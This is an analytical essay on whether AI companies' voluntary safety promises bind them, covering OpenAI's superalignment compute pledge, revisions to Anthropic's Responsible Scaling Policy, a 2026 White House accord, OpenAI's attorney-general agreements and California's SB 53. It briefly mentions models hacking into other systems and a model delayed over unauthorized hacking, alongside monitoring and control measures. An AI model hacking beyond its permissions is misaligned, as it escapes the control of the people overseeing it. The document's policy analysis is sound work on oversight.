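On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. It wrote that over the next four years it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the problem.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The pledge sounded exact, but outsiders didn't know how much computing power that was, and the company gave no yearly schedule. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, it would owe the team 20, or 5 a year if divided evenly. If it was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, the team's 5 would be 0.5% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its pledge while giving safety research far less than the fifth of its computing power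 that a reader might have expected.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Unnamed sources can have grudges, but Leike's signed statement fits their account. OpenAI has not published usage figures that would settle the matter.

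Senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. Altman then described it as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", and OpenAI told the senators it had always meant that. But the announcement had promised the computing power for superalignment. The new version could involve more computing power, since it wasn't limited to what OpenAI had in July 2023. It could also involve much less superalignment research, because testing a chatbot for offensive answers is arguably a safety effort too.

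OpenAI benefited from the pledge as soon as it was made, when the company was recruiting researchers and answering worries about its technology. If it never meant to keep the pledge, the only penalty was criticism a year later. It could have made the pledge binding by promising a number of chip-hours each quarter, letting its cloud provider confirm the total to an auditor, and agreeing to pay a fixed sum into an outside research fund for any shortfall.

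### Nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic published its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was an unusually costly promise for a company to make.

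Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, five of them between February and July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes.

| Date | Version | A notable change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full assessments could wait for six months of improvements to a model instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one |
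| May 2025 | 2.2 | The security standard for the third level no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | An outside trust gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Anthropic revised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

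The May 2025 change narrowed the standard just as it began to matter, in the month Anthropic first applied its third-level safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past safeguards rather than from employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the change was a sound correction or just convenient for the company.

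The 2026 rewrite went further. Under it, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold, and concedes that it often won't have enough information about its competitors to know.

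Other parts of the policy are firmer. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted report that covers a model past the threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met that threshold, so the policy should soon require an outside review like METR's, which was voluntary.

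Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that works at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, but it keeps the original wording online, so anyone can see that it didn't lower the target first.

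It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its word when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had always kept the right to revise the policy, explained the change openly, and posts the earlier versions with the differences marked. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises.

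The revision of the pause commitment was probably not a lie, but people had relied on the old promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the pause commitment had no remedy when the company dropped it.

### The White House accord

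On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signers as Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, and sets out the four layers of control they agreed to:

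1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

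Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. If a promise depends only on a leader's conscience, overseers still have to judge whether that leader can be trusted to keep it.

The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee. These dates make the promise much easier to check. But a company that only aims to hold a meeting can fail to hold it without breaking its promise,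 and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies also didn't define what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the point is correct. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may never learn what they found.

The government can still punish companies. Its AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and in June officials had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Companies may take the accord seriously for fear of such measures. But officials decide case by case when to act, so they could punish a company that kept its promise and spare one that broke it. The accord has no penalty for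 a company that falsely claims to have working controls, and that company's customers will rely on safeguards that don't exist.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI made stronger promises in 2025 because it wanted to restructure without a legal challenge from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. On 28 October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California announced a memorandum of understanding with the company.

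The terms that Delaware published include several about safety:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not investors' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, the nonprofit's board must include at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

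In California, OpenAI also promised to stay in the state and to keep working to reduce AI's risks to teenagers.

The requirement for two separate directors is the easiest to check, because OpenAI publishes the names on both boards. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano now meet it. Christiano joined in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. The rule about what directors may consider is almost impossible to check. A director who approves a risky release to please investors can claim to have thought only of the mission, and an attorney general would have to judge whether the claim was sincere, perhaps using board minutes.

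If OpenAI broke these terms, an attorney general could open an investigation and sue without the company's cooperation. The consequences could be large, since a court might order changes in how OpenAI governs itself. But Delaware's published terms set no fines. The states also had the most leverage before they let the restructuring go ahead, and a future attorney general who wanted to undo it would have to take on a company with thousands of staff and many outside investors.

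### Publishing and following a framework under SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes a company's own safety policy close to legally binding. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers its danger thresholds, safeguards, security against theft and use of outside evaluators.

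The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for large developers the ban also covers statements about following their framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by asking a court for a penalty that depends on how serious the violation was.

SB 53's weak point is that each company writes its own framework. The company must review the document every year, but it can loosen the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that fears a lawsuit also has reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break. The legal duty covers only the framework a company publishes for SB 53. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law, so departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't by itself violate SB 53.

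In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and didn't require the safeguards for this release. Often only the company knows what it meant by a promise, so an overseer does better to demand clear wording before a dispute than to ask about intentions afterwards.

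### How the promises compare

| Promise | Clear about what and when | Outsiders can see | Someone else decides | Cost fixed in advance | Hard to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge (2023) | Partly: a percentage of an unknown amount | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's safety policy (version 3.4) | Partly: firm on reports, loose on pausing | Partly: redacted reports and outside reviews | No | No | No: the board can change it without notice |
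| White House accord (2026) | Partly: some dates, broad duties | Partly: hiring an auditor, but perhaps not the results | No | No | No |
| Attorney general agreements (2025) | Mostly | Partly: who sits on the boards, but not what they discuss | Yes: the attorneys general and the courts | No, though a lawsuit could be costly | Mostly: OpenAI can't change them alone |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Partly: clear duties, but the company sets the standard | Partly: the framework, but little about compliance | Yes: the attorney general and the courts | Yes: up to $1 million per violation | The law, yes; the framework, no |

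Only SB 53 sets a financial penalty for a breach, and the maximum is low, at $1 million per violation. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, so that is about 0.002% of the company's annual revenue.

The expected cost is lower still, because the attorney general may never find out. Suppose OpenAI could release a model a week early by ignoring its framework, and this would raise that week's revenue by 1%, or about $9.6 million. The table shows how the decision depends on the chance that the state proves the breach. The last column instead uses the EU AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI.

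| Chance that the state proves the breach | Expected cost of one SB 53 violation | Violations needed to outweigh a $9.6 million gain | Expected cost of a 3% fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | 960 | $15 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | 96 | $150 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | 20 | $750 million |
| 100% | $1 million | 10 | $1.5 billion |

Under SB 53, a single violation would still be profitable even if it were certain to be detected. A court could find several violations, such as one for each misleading statement, but the law doesn't specify how to count them. The 3% fine would make a breach unprofitable even if the state proved only one in a hundred.

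These numbers leave out damage to reputation, private lawsuits and the cost of defending a case, any of which could easily exceed $1 million. Both laws also set maximum fines, so courts or regulators may impose less. Still, the calculation suggests that California could do more by tying the penalty to revenue than by hiring more investigators, although it needs both.

### The case for voluntary promises

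Companies can make promises much faster than legislators can pass laws. Anthropic, for example, announced that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking by the model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the reason for the delay or stop the company from ending it early.

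Voluntary promises are also easier to correct than laws. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, AI models were mostly chat programs. They now browse the web, write and run code, and work on their own for long periods. A detailed law written in 2023 might have required companies to test for the wrong things.

Supporters also argue that promises prepare the way for law. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and notes that California, New York and the EU's code of practice now call for such frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the order of events fits it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the White House accord, in which the companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Londono's *The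 Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. He describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first attempt to follow these proposals. If one company has already shown that a safeguard is affordable, its competitors will find it harder to tell Congress that it isn't.

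### The case against

Companies tend to keep voluntary promises while doing so is easy and revise them when it becomes hard. Anthropic's history supports this. The company put its third-level safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, and it kept them. It gave up its promise of an unconditional pause before reaching the higher levels, where it expected the safeguards to be very hard to achieve alone and where a broken promise would do the most harm.

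A promise can also replace a law instead of leading to one. On the day the White House accord was signed, Amodei stressed that it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took to mean that the job was done. Trump opposes federal legislation. An Associated Press story, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), concluded that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years before. The accord hasn't ended the effort to legislate, since three serious bills were before Congress by December, but it gives opponents of those bills an easy argument.

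Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball. Liability has an advantage over promises because a company that harms someone may have to pay even if it never promised anything. It works badly for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds what the company owns. For that, overseers need companies to have duties that apply before any harm occurs.

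Voluntary promises are therefore most useful for trying out safeguards and least useful for making a company give up something valuable.

### How a promise can change and still bind

Companies say they must be able to revise their policies, and they have two good reasons. The first is that they learn from experience. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also found that its preset thresholds were ambiguous, because models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but passing didn't prove they were dangerous. A better study, with real laboratory work, took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished.

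The other reason is competition. If one careful company pauses while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence over safety research and policy. This argument is serious, but any company could use it at any time, and a pause that ends whenever a competitor moves ahead offers little protection.

Neither reason requires a company to be able to change its promise overnight. Under the current policy, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A few changes to this procedure would make the promise harder to escape:

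- **Notice.** The company publishes a weaker version 60 days before it applies, so that staff, legislators and customers can object. Stronger versions apply at once.
- **Outside consent.** Someone without a stake in the company has to approve any weakening. Anthropic's trust already approves the choice of external reviewers, so this would extend a power it has.
- **No changes for models already in training.** The company finishes each model under the rules that applied when it began, and can't relax a standard because a model is about to fail it.
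- **An outside judge of exceptions.** If a promise lapses when competitors fall behind on safety, an evaluator with access to several companies decides whether they have.

In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. With 60 days' notice, the new wording would have applied from early September, and the company would have had to write its August risk report under the old wording. It might have reached the same conclusion, but readers wouldn't have had to wonder whether the company had changed the threshold to suit the report.

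The company might call a change like this a clarification, which wouldn't need notice, so the trust would have to classify it. Real emergencies also need an exception. A company that finds that one of its safeguards is dangerous should be able to drop it immediately, as long as it justifies the decision to the trust within days.

Notice and consent don't set a financial penalty for breaking a promise. To add one, a company could deposit money with an independent body and forfeit it if an arbitrator found that it had broken its promise. In the earlier example, where the breach would gain the company $9.6 million and have a one in ten chance of being exposed, a deposit of about $100 million would make the breach unprofitable on average. As in Schelling's solution, the company would have something to lose by breaking its word, but no blackmail would be involved. A company that was confident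 of keeping its promise would risk little by agreeing to the deposit, so a refusal would give overseers some reason to doubt the promise.

Without writing any safety standards, legislators could make it harder for companies to revise their promises. SB 53 already requires companies to publish and justify a material change to their framework within 30 days of making it. Requiring this 60 days before the change instead would give the attorney general time to ask questions while the old promise still applied.
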